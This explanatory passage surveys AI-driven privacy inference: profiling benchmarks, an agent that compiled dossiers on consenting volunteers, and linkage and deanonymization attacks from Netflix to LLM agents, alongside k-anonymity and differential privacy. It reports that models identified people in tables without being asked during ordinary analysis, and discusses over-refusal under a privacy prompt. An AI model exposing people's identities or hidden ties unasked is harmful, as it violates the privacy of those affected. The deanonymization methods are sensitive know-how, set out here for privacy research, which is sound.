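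As an invented example, suppose Ana's posts leaked her address (sensitivity 4), the fact that she has a partner (3) and her taste in food (1). A system gets half credit for the address by finding the right city, correctly infers that she has a partner and misses her taste in food. Its score is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 3 + 0 × 1) / (4 + 3 + 1) = 5/8, or about 0.63.

Argus scored 0.55, and the next best system, a single agent with the same search and image tools, scored 0.44. Peng and colleagues resampled the 50 users and found a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.15 for this gap. A VLM that looked at each post separately and then combined the results scored 0.33, and a language model that read only the text scored 0.22. Argus took about nine minutes per account.

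Argus got 71% of the facts right at some level of precision, but it scored 0.55 because it lost credit for vague answers and for missing sensitive facts.

Argus had its largest lead over the single agent on facts that require clues from several posts, scoring 0.56 against 0.39. Peng and colleagues report that Argus scored between 0.56 and 0.66 on each of their four levels of difficulty, but they give its overall score as 0.55, which is too low to be an average of the four. They don't explain the discrepancy, so the cross-post score is best treated as approximate.

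They also ran ablations, in which they removed one part of Argus at a time and repeated the test.

| Version | Facts right at some level | PES | PES on cross-post facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Argus | 71% | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| No first pass over all the posts | 61% | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| No store of hypotheses | 66% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| No search for further evidence | 58% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| No checking of evidence | 74% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
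| No graph linking posts and evidence | 63% | 0.46 | 0.38 |

The largest overall drop came from removing the part of Argus that looks for further evidence with map searches, web searches and text recognition. Much of what Argus finds therefore depends on lookups that an outsider can do as easily as the platform can.

Without the checks, Argus got more facts right at some level, 74% instead of 71%, but its answers were less precise and its PES fell. Peng and colleagues take this as evidence that PES is the better measure, since simple accuracy rewards broad guesses.

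However, PES doesn't penalise most false claims. The profiles contain 1,393 facts, but PES counts only the 781 that the posts leak. If Argus inferred that a single woman had a husband, the score for her profile would not change unless her marital status was one of the leaked facts. Even then, a wrong answer would lower the score no more than giving no answer. PES is therefore closer to a detection rate than to a measure of how reliable Argus's conclusions are, and it can't be used to calculate a false-positive rate.

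GPT-5.5 graded whether each answer matched the true one, and it is also the main model inside Argus. When two people checked a sample covering 78 facts, the grader agreed with their final verdict on 94.0% of decisions about whether an answer addressed the right fact, and on 91.2% of decisions about its precision. The systems ranked in the same order under the human verdicts, so bias in the grader probably doesn't explain the result.

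Peng and colleagues give no separate results for relationships. Their appendix divides the 28 kinds of fact into four groups, and facts about relationships fall into more than one. Family members are in the identity group, with facts such as name and birthday. Argus scored 0.61 on this group and the single agent scored 0.50. Marital status and sexual orientation are in a group with religion, politics, visa status and legal status. Argus scored 0.52 on that group and the single agent scored 0.41, and every system did worse on it than on the other three.

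Even a separate score for marital status would not measure what an observer of Ana wants to know, because none of the 28 kinds of fact is the identity of a partner's account. For the woman who bakes the matcha cake, for example, the right answer is that she is single.

### Hidden ties between people who post separately

| Test | What the model gets | What it must decide | Where the right answer comes from |
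|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | One photograph showing both people | Which of six relationships they have | Majority vote of strangers |
| Girard and colleagues | 20 seconds of both people talking | Whether they already knew each other | A record of whether they had met |
| Peng and colleagues | Ten posts by one invented person | Up to 28 kinds of private fact | The invented profile |

The first two tests start with the two people already paired. Ana and Ben's observer has to pick their two accounts out of thousands and work out that they are a couple, often from pictures that show only one of them. SopriBench requires a system to combine scattered posts, but they all come from one fictional person's account. None of the tests measures how accurately a model finds hidden ties between real people who post separately, or how often it infers a tie that doesn't exist.

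A test that did so would need couples who had kept their relationship off their accounts and were willing to confirm it to researchers. It would also need many more pairs who are not couples, including the siblings and close friends a model is most likely to mistake for couples. Such data is hard to share. Peng and colleagues say they invented their labels partly because real users' labels are sensitive.

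The test would also have to be large. FriendBench has 48 pairs of strangers, so the lowest nonzero false-positive rate it can measure is 1 in 48, or about 2%. If only 1 pair in 1,000 is a couple, a method that catches every couple would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for even half of its flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a method's rate is that low, researchers would have to run it on about 3,000 pairs who are not couples with no false flags.

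## What did AI agents find out about real volunteers?

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) investigated volunteers and asked them to check the results, because only someone who knows about a hidden relationship can confirm that a model has found it. The team, from ETH Zurich, Cedar Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, built an agent that starts with a person's name and enough detail to distinguish them from others with the same name. It searches for material, compares what it finds, tests its own guesses and writes a dossier, with almost no human help.

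The agent searched far more than public posts. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists social networks, public registers, websites, photographs and commercial databases among the agent's sources. Some of these databases search data leaked in past breaches. The agent had no access to closed government or company systems, so anyone could have looked up the same things, sometimes for a fee. But Ana didn't choose to publish her entry in a property register or a customer list that thieves stole from a shop. The results therefore probably overstate what an observer could learn from public posts alone.

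### Against professional investigators

Paleka and colleagues compared the agent with three private investigators, whom they hired at an average of $72 an hour. The investigators and the agent answered 88 set questions about seven volunteers, covering family, romantic relationships, where they lived and other personal details. The investigators could use their usual tools, including paid databases and AI services.

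The investigators spent about four hours on each case and answered 55% of the questions correctly, at an average cost of $284. The agent matched that score for $16. With an average budget of $70, it answered 78% correctly. It also answered 15 questions that none of the three investigators could.

Seven people is a small sample. If the 88 questions were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 78% would run from about 69% to 86%. But each person was the subject of about a dozen questions, which are all hard if that person has left few traces online, so the true uncertainty is larger.

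The conditions also put the investigators at a disadvantage. They couldn't interview witnesses or visit places, and some online sources were off limits. They worked for only half a day per case and might have caught up with more time. The comparison supports the narrower claim that the agent does a few hours of desk research at least as well as a professional and much more cheaply.

The agent scored 78%, so it did not answer 22% of the questions correctly. For private social ties, it matters whether the agent left those answers blank, which does Ana no harm, or confidently gave a wrong name, which could start a rumour about two people who barely know each other.

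### What the volunteers read about themselves

In a separate study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers. The dossiers averaged 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100 each. The project went through ethical review and the volunteers gave informed consent, according to *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿. Of the volunteers, 89 read their whole dossier and filled in a questionnaire.

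The volunteers rated the accuracy of the agents' findings at 8.2 out of 10 on average. About 80% saw at least one fact they thought was extremely hard to find, and the median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings. The median volunteer estimated that a person would need 30 hours to produce something similar, and 12% doubted that a specialist could do it at all. And 27% thought the findings could seriously harm them or people close to them.

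The volunteers were well placed to judge whether the facts were right, but much less so to judge the 30-hour figure, since few people know how fast a professional investigator works.

The volunteers also don't represent the public, because everyone in the study had agreed to be investigated. People with a secret affair have a good reason to stay out of such a study, which would make hidden ties rarer among the volunteers than in the population. But people who sign up to have an AI agent investigate them may also spend more time online than most, which would make them easier to profile. About 50 volunteers didn't complete the review. The ratings overstate the agent's performance if these volunteers quit because their dossiers were thin, and understate the harm if they quit because the contents upset them.

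### The ties it found

The agent worked out the periods of one volunteer's former and current relationships and found that they overlapped. The volunteer confirmed this and, according to 爱范儿, had believed the affair was well hidden.

An agent can infer an affair even when neither relationship is secret. Suppose someone appears in pictures with one partner until May, but a friend's picture from March shows the same person kissing their next partner. The agent can find the overlap only by comparing the dates. This inference is also easy to get wrong. If the former partner took the May picture in January and posted it late, the first relationship may have ended in February, and the agent would report an affair that never happened.

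One dossier also revealed that a volunteer's father had disappeared years earlier and is still missing, which most of the volunteer's friends didn't know. Antipov also describes an unpublicised family connection to a high-ranking military officer and a relative in a psychiatric institution. The agent found a home address that its owner was sure had never been online, and identified the owners of anonymous accounts.

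Some of the surprising facts came from what the volunteers' relatives and acquaintances had left online, from old publications, and from technical data attached to files. As with Chloe's pictures of Ana, the volunteers could do little about these. Their consent also covered only part of what the agent found. The relative in the institution and the former partner whose relationship supplied half of the timeline presumably never agreed to anything.

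Paleka and colleagues write that the agent "occasionally" recovers evidence of affairs and hidden relatives. These cases show that an agent can find hidden ties between real people, but not how often it would succeed. To calculate a detection rate, the researchers would need to know how many volunteers had such ties, and volunteers whose secrets the agent missed had good reason not to reveal them.

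### The mistakes

About 97% of the volunteers found at least one error in their dossiers, though they rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 on average. In a closer check of the dossiers on 20 volunteers, about 3% of the claims were false and another 2% couldn't be confirmed or refuted.

These figures are consistent because the dossiers are long. If each claim independently has a 3% chance of being false, a document with 115 claims has a 97% chance of containing at least one false claim, since 0.97^115 is about 0.03. A 12,800-word text probably makes more than 115 claims.

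Most of the mistakes would do little damage, but the volunteers or researchers who assessed the false statements judged that 13% could cause serious harm. In a dossier of 300 claims, about 9 would be false, and about one of those could cause serious harm. The agent wrongly accused one volunteer of exaggerating professional achievements, an error the volunteer thought could end a career.

In the oddest error, the agent found a Facebook account that a household had set up for its cat and took the cat for the volunteer's sister. This may have happened because a pet's page can show the same home and relatives as a sister's page would. If so, more pictures of the living room would not have helped, just as more pictures of two people at dinner don't show whether they are a couple or close friends.

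The 3% error rate also can't be applied to inferred relationships, because it covers every claim in the dossier, including many that are easy to look up, such as where somebody went to university. If only 10 of the 300 claims were about relationships that nobody had stated, 8 of those 10 could be wrong and the overall rate could still be 3%. Inferred relationships are probably the least reliable part of a dossier, since they depend on several other claims being right.

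The volunteers could pick out the errors because they knew their own lives. A suspicious employer or a jealous ex reading the same dossier can judge it only by its general quality. If they check ten facts and find them all correct, a false claim about an affair will look trustworthy too.

### Planted false clues

People who can't remove what others have posted might try to mislead the agent instead. Paleka and colleagues tested this on one volunteer by planting false details that were reversible and unlikely to attract other people's attention. These included thanks to an invented girlfriend in a research paper's acknowledgements, a different birth year and home town on the volunteer's social media profiles, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn.

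The agent cross-checked these details against other sources and, in its dossier, described the volunteer as engaging in deliberate, light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, because checking whether she existed used about 5% more of the budget, or around $5 on a typical dossier.

The arithmetic of likelihood ratios suggests why she did so badly. Suppose that thanks in an acknowledgement are 100 times more probable if the girlfriend exists than if she doesn't. Suppose also that 2% of real girlfriends would leave no other trace that the agent could find, while an invented one never leaves any. Finding nothing else then has a likelihood ratio of 0.02, and the two pieces of evidence together have a ratio of 100 × 0.02 = 2. A strong clue has become an almost worthless one. (The numbers are invented, and nothing shows that the agent reasons in odds.)

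The planted details also left all the true ones in place, and the agent learned from the inconsistencies that the volunteer had something to protect. A more thorough deception, such as having a friend pose in pictures for a year, might work better. This was a light trial on a single person, so it is weak evidence about decoys in general. But it suggests that small changes, such as altering a birthday here and there, are close to useless against an agent that compares sources.

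### Practical obscurity

Much of what the agent used had been available for years. Anyone can see a decade-old forum post, a university's list of prize winners or a friend's party pictures, but they are on different sites, and hardly anyone would spend days collecting them to learn about an ordinary person. Lawyers call the resulting protection "practical obscurity".

The US Supreme Court used the phrase "practical obscurity" in 1989, when it allowed the FBI to withhold a summary of a man's criminal record from journalists. The individual entries were public records at courthouses and police stations, but the court held that compiling them in a single file raised a separate privacy interest. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about Google, finding that a search for someone's name produces a profile that a reader could otherwise have assembled only with great difficulty.

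Practical obscurity depends on how much it costs to investigate someone, and Paleka and colleagues measured how far that cost has fallen. At the investigators' rate, the 30 hours of work that volunteers estimated would cost about $2,160, compared with $100 for the agent's dossier. For $10,000, a client could have the investigators answer the set questions about 35 people, or have the agent answer them equally well about 625. Earlier in 2026, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues had already concluded in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that practical obscurity no longer protects people who post under pseudonyms.

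Cheap investigations also make false positives less of a protection against a citywide search for hidden couples, because an agent can take each resident in turn and consider only that person's contacts. In a city of a million adults with 300 contacts each, that leaves at most 300 million pairs to consider instead of about 500 billion. At $16 a person, the search would cost $16 million, which a government could afford but most individuals couldn't.

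Paleka and colleagues argue that without legal limits, AI gives governments and others unprecedented power over people's speech and privacy. They have not released their agent's code, and they want AI companies to test models before release for the ability to investigate people intrusively, much as companies already test for hacking ability. After the volunteers read their dossiers, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help.

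## What does k-anonymity guarantee, and how do linkage attacks get round it?

In a linkage attack, the adversary starts with a record that has no name on it and tries to identify the person by matching the record's details with a source that does have names. The agent that wrote dossiers on named volunteers worked in the opposite direction, from names to facts. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney developed k-anonymity in the late 1990s to stop linkage attacks, and Sweeney had shown how easy they were by carrying one out.

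### A governor's medical records

A Massachusetts agency that bought health insurance for state employees held medical records on about 135,000 employees and relatives. Believing that the records were anonymous, it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Sweeney recounts in *k-anonymity* (2002) that she then paid $20 for the Cambridge voter list, which gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. The medical records also included ZIP code, birth date and sex. William Weld, the state's governor, lived in Cambridge. Six voters shared his birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code, so anyone with both files could read his diagnoses and prescriptions.

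Weld was not unusually easy to identify. Using the 1990 US census, Sweeney estimated that ZIP code, sex and date of birth were probably enough to single out 87% of the population. Details like these, which don't name anyone but together can identify one person, are called quasi-identifiers.

A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. A publisher achieves this by making details less specific, for example by giving only the year of birth or replacing the last digit of the ZIP code with a star. These are six of the eleven rows in Sweeney's example, where k is 2 and the quasi-identifiers are race, birth year, sex and ZIP code.

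| Race | Birth year | Sex | ZIP code | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1965 | M | 0214* | Shortness of breath |
| Black | 1965 | M | 0214* | Chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | F | 0213* | Hypertension |
| Black | 1965 | F | 0213* | Hypertension |
| Black | 1964 | F | 0213* | Obesity |
| Black | 1964 | F | 0213* | Chest pain |

For this table, k-anonymity guarantees only that anyone who looks up a person by the first four columns will find either no rows or at least two, and that those columns give no way to choose between the matching rows. Anyone can check this by counting rows, so no AI model can make it false.

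### What a group can still give away

Suppose a neighbour knows that a black woman born in 1965, living in an area whose ZIP code starts with 0213, is in the table. Two rows match her and both list hypertension, so the neighbour learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers. Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-diversity*, pointed out that k-anonymity allows this whenever everyone in a group has the same sensitive value. A larger k doesn't necessarily help, because a hundred matching rows would also reveal her diagnosis if they all listed the same one.

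The adversary may also know something that isn't in the table. The two women born in 1964 have different problems, obesity and chest pain. A colleague who knows that one of them is slim can rule out obesity and conclude that she went to the doctor with chest pain. Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed a stricter condition, ℓ-diversity, which requires a variety of sensitive values in every group. This prevents the hypertension problem and makes the colleague rule out more values, but the publisher still has to guess how many values an adversary could rule out.

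Joining two k-anonymous tables can also break k-anonymity. In another of Sweeney's examples, one table gives exact birth years but shortens some ZIP codes, while another, from the same records, gives full ZIP codes but only the decade of birth for some people. Each is 2-anonymous, but both include the medical problem, and joining them on that column leaves only one row for a white man born in 1964 in ZIP code 02138. Sweeney's remedy is to treat every column already published as a quasi-identifier in later releases. A single hospital could do that, but a hospital and an insurer that publish separately probably wouldn't know they needed to.

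### Choosing the columns in advance

The k-anonymity guarantee covers only the columns that the publisher has listed as quasi-identifiers. Sweeney explicitly assumes that the data holder can tell which details in the private data might also appear elsewhere. She accepts that a holder can't always know what each recipient knows, and suggests using policies and contracts to make up for this.

This assumption is fairly reasonable for hospital records and voter lists, but it can fail even there. The textbook chapter *Inference Control* describes how Sweeney and colleagues revisited a public-health study of 50 Californian homes in 2017. They could identify 25% of participants by name and 28% by address. After they replaced birth years with ten-year ranges, they could still identify 3% by name and 18% by address, because the data also contained details such as the type of housing.

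### The Netflix attack

The assumption is much harder to defend when the data are about what people do. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a better way of recommending films. To help contestants, it published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with the names removed. Each rating came with the film's title and a date.

Any of these ratings could be a quasi-identifier. One subscriber may have mentioned three films to a colleague over lunch, while another may have reviewed five others online. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, therefore drop the fixed list of quasi-identifiers. In their model, anything the adversary knows about a person can be used to identify that person.

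Their attack starts with a few films that the target has seen, with approximate ratings and dates, and gives every record in the data a score. For each known film, a record earns points for having a similar rating and a similar date. The program then multiplies the points by a weight that depends on how many subscribers rated the film:

weight = 1 / log(number of subscribers who rated it).

A film that 100 people rated counts 2.5 times as much as one that 100,000 people rated. As with likelihood ratios, having seen an obscure documentary is stronger evidence of who someone is than having seen a blockbuster, because far fewer people have seen it.

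The program doesn't automatically accept the record with the highest score, because some record always has the highest score, even if the target isn't in the data. Netflix had published only about an eighth of its subscribers, so this mattered. The program calculates how far the best record stands out, a quantity that Narayanan and Shmatikov call eccentricity:

eccentricity = (highest score − second-highest score) / standard deviation of all the scores.

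Narayanan and Shmatikov's program divides the gap between the two best scores by the standard deviation, and reports a match only if the result, called the eccentricity, is above 1.5. If the best score is 9, the next is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, the eccentricity is 2.5 and the program reports a match. If the next score is 8, the eccentricity is only 0.5 and the program reports no match. They tested this rule by deleting the target's record and running the program again, and it usually reported no match.

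The attack singled out 99% of records using eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates up to 14 days out. Two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough for 68% of records. For the other 32%, two ratings reduced the possibilities from 480,189 records to the equivalent of about eight. Without dates, knowing six out of eight films from outside the 500 most popular was enough to identify 84% of subscribers.

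In these tests, the adversary's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves, with errors added. Narayanan and Shmatikov also tried real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen people on the film site IMDb. Two of these people matched a Netflix record, with eccentricities of about 28 and 15, while for nearly all the others the figure was 2 or less. Nobody confirmed the two matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to arise by chance. The sample is much too small to show what share of IMDb users an adversary could find. The Netflix record matched to one of the two showed strong opinions on political and religious films that the person's public ratings had not revealed.

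Netflix had not made its data k-anonymous, so the attack did not break a k-anonymous release, but it showed that k-anonymity was impractical for data of this kind. Most subscribers had no close match in the data, even when records were compared only by which films people had rated, without the ratings or dates. To give every record an exact match on every film, Netflix would have had to delete or blur so much that the contest would have been pointless.

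### Matching people by the shape of their network

Relationships can be quasi-identifiers too. In the late 1990s, Iceland planned a national medical research database with encrypted identities. Icelandic family trees are public, and *Inference Control* explains that someone could have used them to recognise a patient by the number of the patient's aunts, uncles, great-aunts and great-uncles.

In *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009) turned this idea into an attack on whole networks. Suppose a company publishes its social network without names, as a set of dots (people) joined by lines (ties). The adversary has a different network with names, such as the public contact lists on another site. Friends on one site are often friends on the other, so the two networks have partly similar shapes.

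The adversary first needs some "seeds", people whose dots are already known. Four mutual friends are often enough. If the adversary knows roughly how many contacts each of them has, and how many each pair has in common, those numbers may match only one group of four dots.

The attack then uses the dots it has identified to find others. Suppose the adversary has already found the dots for four of Ana's friends. For every remaining dot, the program counts the lines to those four and divides by the square root of the dot's total number of lines. A dot with 16 lines, four of them to Ana's friends, scores 4 / 4 = 1. A celebrity's dot with 10,000 lines might also be joined to all four friends, but it scores only 4 / 100 = 0.04. The program accepts the best dot if it stands out from the next best, by the same test as in the Netflix attack. It then runs the comparison in reverse and keeps the match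 only if the dot also leads back to Ana. The program can then use Ana's dot to find her other friends.

Narayanan and Shmatikov tried this on real data, using 3.3 million Flickr accounts to put names to 224,000 Twitter accounts. They knew the right answer for about 27,000 people, whose names or usernames matched on the two sites, and gave the program 150 of them as seeds. It identified 30.8% correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and made no guess about the remaining 57%. (These figures give more weight to people with many contacts.) Of the wrong answers, 41% were people directly connected to the right one. The attack worked even though fewer than 15% of these people's relationships appeared on both sites.

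With too few seeds, the process stops after a few dozen matches. In tests on networks of more than 100,000 people, the chance that it would spread widely rose steeply between about 15 and 45 seeds.

In the Netflix data, the adversary learns which films someone watched, whereas in a network the adversary learns that two people are connected by identifying both of them. A team used this kind of attack in 2011 to win a contest on the data-science site Kaggle, in which entrants had to predict which links in a network with the names removed were real. The network came from Flickr, so the team matched its members to Flickr accounts and looked up some of the answers. In *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* (2011), the team counts a link as exposed only if the attack has identified both people. If an attack identifies 31% of people correctly, and successes are independent, it would expose about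 10% of links. The true figure is probably higher, because identifying one person makes it easier to identify their friends.

Some researchers tried to adapt k-anonymity to networks by adding lines until each person's surroundings looked like those of k − 1 others. Narayanan and Shmatikov object that these methods assume an adversary who knows only a little about the area around one person, not one who has a whole second network. They also give an example in which k-anonymity holds but protects nothing. If a company published its entire network twice, every dot would have an exact copy, so the release would be 2-anonymous. But if Ana's dot has a line to Ben's in one copy, it has one in the other too, so the adversary doesn't need to know which copy is real.

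The same attack could work on photographs. Narayanan and Shmatikov note that pictures of people together form a network without names, in which each face is a dot and a line joins two faces that appear in the same picture. Chloe's group photographs would therefore be useful to an adversary even if she never tagged anybody.

### What language models add

The older attacks needed data in tables or networks, and someone had to design a scoring rule for each dataset. Two papers from 2026 test how far language models remove these requirements.

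Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, repeated the Netflix attack with agents that could read files and run code but had no web access. Instead of a scoring rule, the agents got general instructions in plain English to compare films, ratings and dates. For each of 1,000 subscribers, the agent received between two and eight of that person's ratings and had to find their record among the 1,000. The researchers had shifted about half of the ratings by one star and moved the dates by up to three weeks. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. The two columns for the classical method use different limits on how many days apart two matching dates could be.

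| Known ratings | Classical method, 14 days | Classical method, 21 days | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0 | 60.2 | 79.2 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 90.5 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 97.3 |
| 6 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 93.1 |
| 8 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 97.3 |

With only two ratings, GPT-5 did much better than the classical method. Ko and colleagues compare its 79.2% with 56.0% for the classical method, but 60.2% is the fairer baseline because they had moved dates by up to 21 days. Claude 4.5 did no better than the classical method, and its results varied by 19 points across three samples of subscribers. It often failed to choose between several candidates where GPT-5 used small differences in dates and ratings to pick one. Once the adversary knows four or more ratings, there is little room for improvement.

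These figures can't be compared with the 68% from the original paper, where the program had to pick from 480,189 records but had more accurate dates. Every subscriber in the new test also had a matching record, so an agent that always guessed was not penalised for false matches. The clearest result is that a general-purpose model can now do as well as a specialised attack without anybody designing one.

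Ko and colleagues also studied the 20 million searches by 657,000 people that AOL published in 2006. AOL had replaced each name with a number, but journalists soon identified some of the people. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which people gave away their own identity, for instance by searching for their own name, and selected 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. For 10 of the 40, an agent with web access proposed a name that the researchers could support with public evidence. The 40 were chosen for their rich clues, so this success rate does not apply to AOL users in general, and evidence that fits a person's searches is weaker than confirmation from the person. The agent identified only one person from 30 ordinary chatbot conversations with the names masked, because the clues were usually too thin.

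An agent may also identify people when nobody has asked it to. Ko and colleagues built a test called InferLink, in which each task has two invented tables of ten people, one with identities and one without, and exactly one person is in both. In some tasks the user asks for ordinary analysis, such as whether customers who write more reviews spend more. In others the user asks the agent to find anyone who appears in both tables, or one particular customer. The researchers then repeated the test with a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's request) telling it to protect privacy.

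| Model and request | Identified the person | With privacy prompt | Completed the task | With privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, ordinary analysis | 13% | 0% | 87% | 77% |
| GPT-5, find anyone in both | 85% | 0% | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5, find one customer | 85% | 2% | 87% | 82% |
| Claude 4.5, ordinary analysis | 77% | 7% | 97% | 92% |
| Claude 4.5, find anyone in both | 92% | 7% | 98% | 82% |
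| Claude 4.5, find one customer | 98% | 3% | 99% | 45% |

During ordinary analysis, Claude 4.5 identified the person in about three-quarters of cases. The privacy prompt nearly stopped this, but it also made both models worse at their tasks. The biggest drop, from 99% to 45%, came when Claude 4.5 had to find one customer. Ko and colleagues call this over-refusal, although the prompt was arguably meant to make models refuse to identify people. The ordinary analysis gives a cleaner measure of the loss in performance, which was 5 points for Claude 4.5 and 10 for GPT-5. InferLink's tables are tiny and contain no near-duplicates, so real data would be harder to link. The prompt also gives no protection against an adversary who writes the model's instructions.

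### Matching accounts from free text

Lermen and colleagues matched accounts by what people had written, without using tables. Their system follows the same order as the Netflix attack. A language model first summarises the revealing details in a person's posts, such as a profession, a city or a rare hobby. The system turns each summary into a list of numbers, much as Backes and colleagues did with check-ins, and picks the closest candidates. A model that reasons at greater length then compares the candidates and chooses one or none. Finally, the system ranks its matches by confidence and keeps only the strongest, which serves the same purpose as the eccentricity test.

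The researchers measured recall, the share of people with a true match whom the system found, at 90% precision, meaning that 90% of the matches it reported were right. In one test, they removed direct identifiers and tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. Recall was 68.3% with 1,000 candidate accounts and 55.2% with 89,000. A version of the Netflix attack adapted to jobs, schools and programming languages had a recall of 0.1%. In another test, they split each Reddit user's comments into two halves at least a year apart and matched the halves among 10,000 candidates. Recall was 67.3%, compared with 0.4% for the older method.

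A third test used only people's comments about films, and recall was 8.5%. Recall rose with the number of films a person had mentioned in both places, from 3.1% for one film to 48.1% for ten or more. Two precise Netflix ratings with dates are therefore much more revealing than a couple of casual remarks.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are probably easier than real life. People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn aren't trying to hide, and two halves of one Reddit history are more alike than a public account and a secret one.

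Their claim about rare matches is weaker than it looks, because they tested on only 5,000 accounts without a match. They estimate that if only one account in 10,000 had a match, a simpler version of the system would still have a recall of about 9% at 90% precision. But even if the system made no mistakes on those 5,000 accounts, it could still wrongly match up to 0.06% of accounts without a match. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match, and the system would find about 9 of those but could wrongly match up to 600 others.

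The paper also argues that k-anonymity and differential privacy assume attackers who use direct matching or statistical queries. This is a fair description of k-anonymity, since Sweeney says it protects against linking by direct matching and that other inferences may still identify people. It doesn't fit differential privacy, whose definition makes no assumption about the attacker's method.

### No list of columns for a photograph

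When preparing their test data, Lermen and colleagues had to decide which details in free text identify a person, which is as close as anyone comes to listing the quasi-identifiers in a post. They removed names, usernames and personal web addresses, but kept universities, hobbies, local businesses and the names of colleagues, because a web search for any one of these would not lead to the author. An agent with web access then correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users from what was left and wrongly named 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

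A longer list wouldn't solve the problem. *Inference Control* notes that about 33 bits of information are enough to identify one person in the world. A detail that one person in ten shares supplies about 3.3 bits, so ten such details can be enough if they are independent. A photograph of a kitchen might contain ten ordinary-looking details, such as the worktop, the kettle, the view, the time of day and a brand of coffee.

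Which details matter also depends on what other people post. Ana's worktop was useless to an observer until Ben posted a picture of his running shoes in front of the same one. If Ana's picture was already online, Ben's post turned her worktop into a quasi-identifier, and she may never have seen his post. Reviewing her own picture could not have caught this. Practical obscurity used to make it fairly safe to leave such details off the list of quasi-identifiers, but it no longer does.

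A photograph would be k-anonymous only if at least k − 1 others matched it in every detail that anyone might ever compare. The publisher of a table can make a column less precise for everyone at once, but a photograph has no columns.

### What k-anonymity never promised about ties

Even with a perfect list of quasi-identifiers, k-anonymity would not directly protect ties between people. Sweeney's definition assumes that each row describes one person, and it counts rows that look alike. A tie involves two people, so it can show up as a pattern across rows even if every row stays hidden in its group.

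Suppose Ana and Ben both answer a household survey, and the survey office publishes a 5-anonymous table. It includes a random number for each household so that researchers can study families. The number appears nowhere else, so the office has no reason to list it as a quasi-identifier. An observer can't tell which of five rows is Ana's or which of another five is Ben's, but can see that one household number appears in both groups. Suppose this is 20 times as likely if they are a couple as if they are not. If the observer had already estimated from public posts a 62% probability that they are a couple, the odds would go from 1.6 to 32, a probability of about 97%, even though the table is 5-anonymous.

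The Australian state of Victoria published records of a billion journeys made with 15 million public transport tickets, after disguising the card numbers. Researchers found that people could usually recognise their own card from the times they had touched in and out on just one or two journeys. Those people could then identify others they had travelled with by looking for cards that had made the same journeys.

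## What does differential privacy bound, and does a stronger model weaken it?

The 5-anonymous survey table multiplied the observer's odds that Ana and Ben are a couple by 20, and k-anonymity sets no limit on that multiplier. Differential privacy (DP) caps it at a value the publisher chooses in advance.

### Two datasets that differ by one tie

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, published the definition in 2006. It concerns two datasets, x and x′, that are identical except for one privacy unit. The unit is whatever piece of data the publisher has decided to protect, such as one record, one person or, for Ana and Ben, one tie. A mechanism M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

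Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The publisher picks ε (epsilon), and e is about 2.718. Adding or removing one tie can multiply the probability of any output by at most about 1.105 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 22,000 at ε = 10. The condition applies in both directions, so it also limits how far a probability can fall.

If a publisher set ε to zero, the output would be useless, because every dataset would give the same outputs with the same probabilities. This would achieve Dalenius's aim only because readers learned nothing. For a dataset of n units, an ε much smaller than 1/n has nearly the same effect. Changing one unit at a time turns any such dataset into any other in at most n steps, and each step changes the probability of an output by a factor of at most e^ε. All n steps together then change the probabilities very little, so a town full of couples would produce any given figures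 with almost the same probability as a town full of single people.

Many mechanisms satisfy a looser version, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which adds a small allowance δ (delta):

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Publishers set the allowance δ far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset, because δ = 1/n permits a mechanism that exposes somebody every time. Dwork and colleagues give the example of a mechanism that picks one person at random and publishes that person's data in full. Any one person's data affects the output with a probability of only 1/n, so the mechanism satisfies the looser condition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

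### Adding noise to a count

Suppose the survey office wants to publish the number of couples in Ana's neighbourhood, and the privacy unit is one tie. The office first works out the sensitivity of the count, which is the most that one unit can change it. Here the sensitivity is 1. The office then adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a peak centred on zero that falls away exponentially on both sides. For a sensitivity of 1, the probability density of noise y is

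h(y) = (ε / 2) × e^(−ε|y|).

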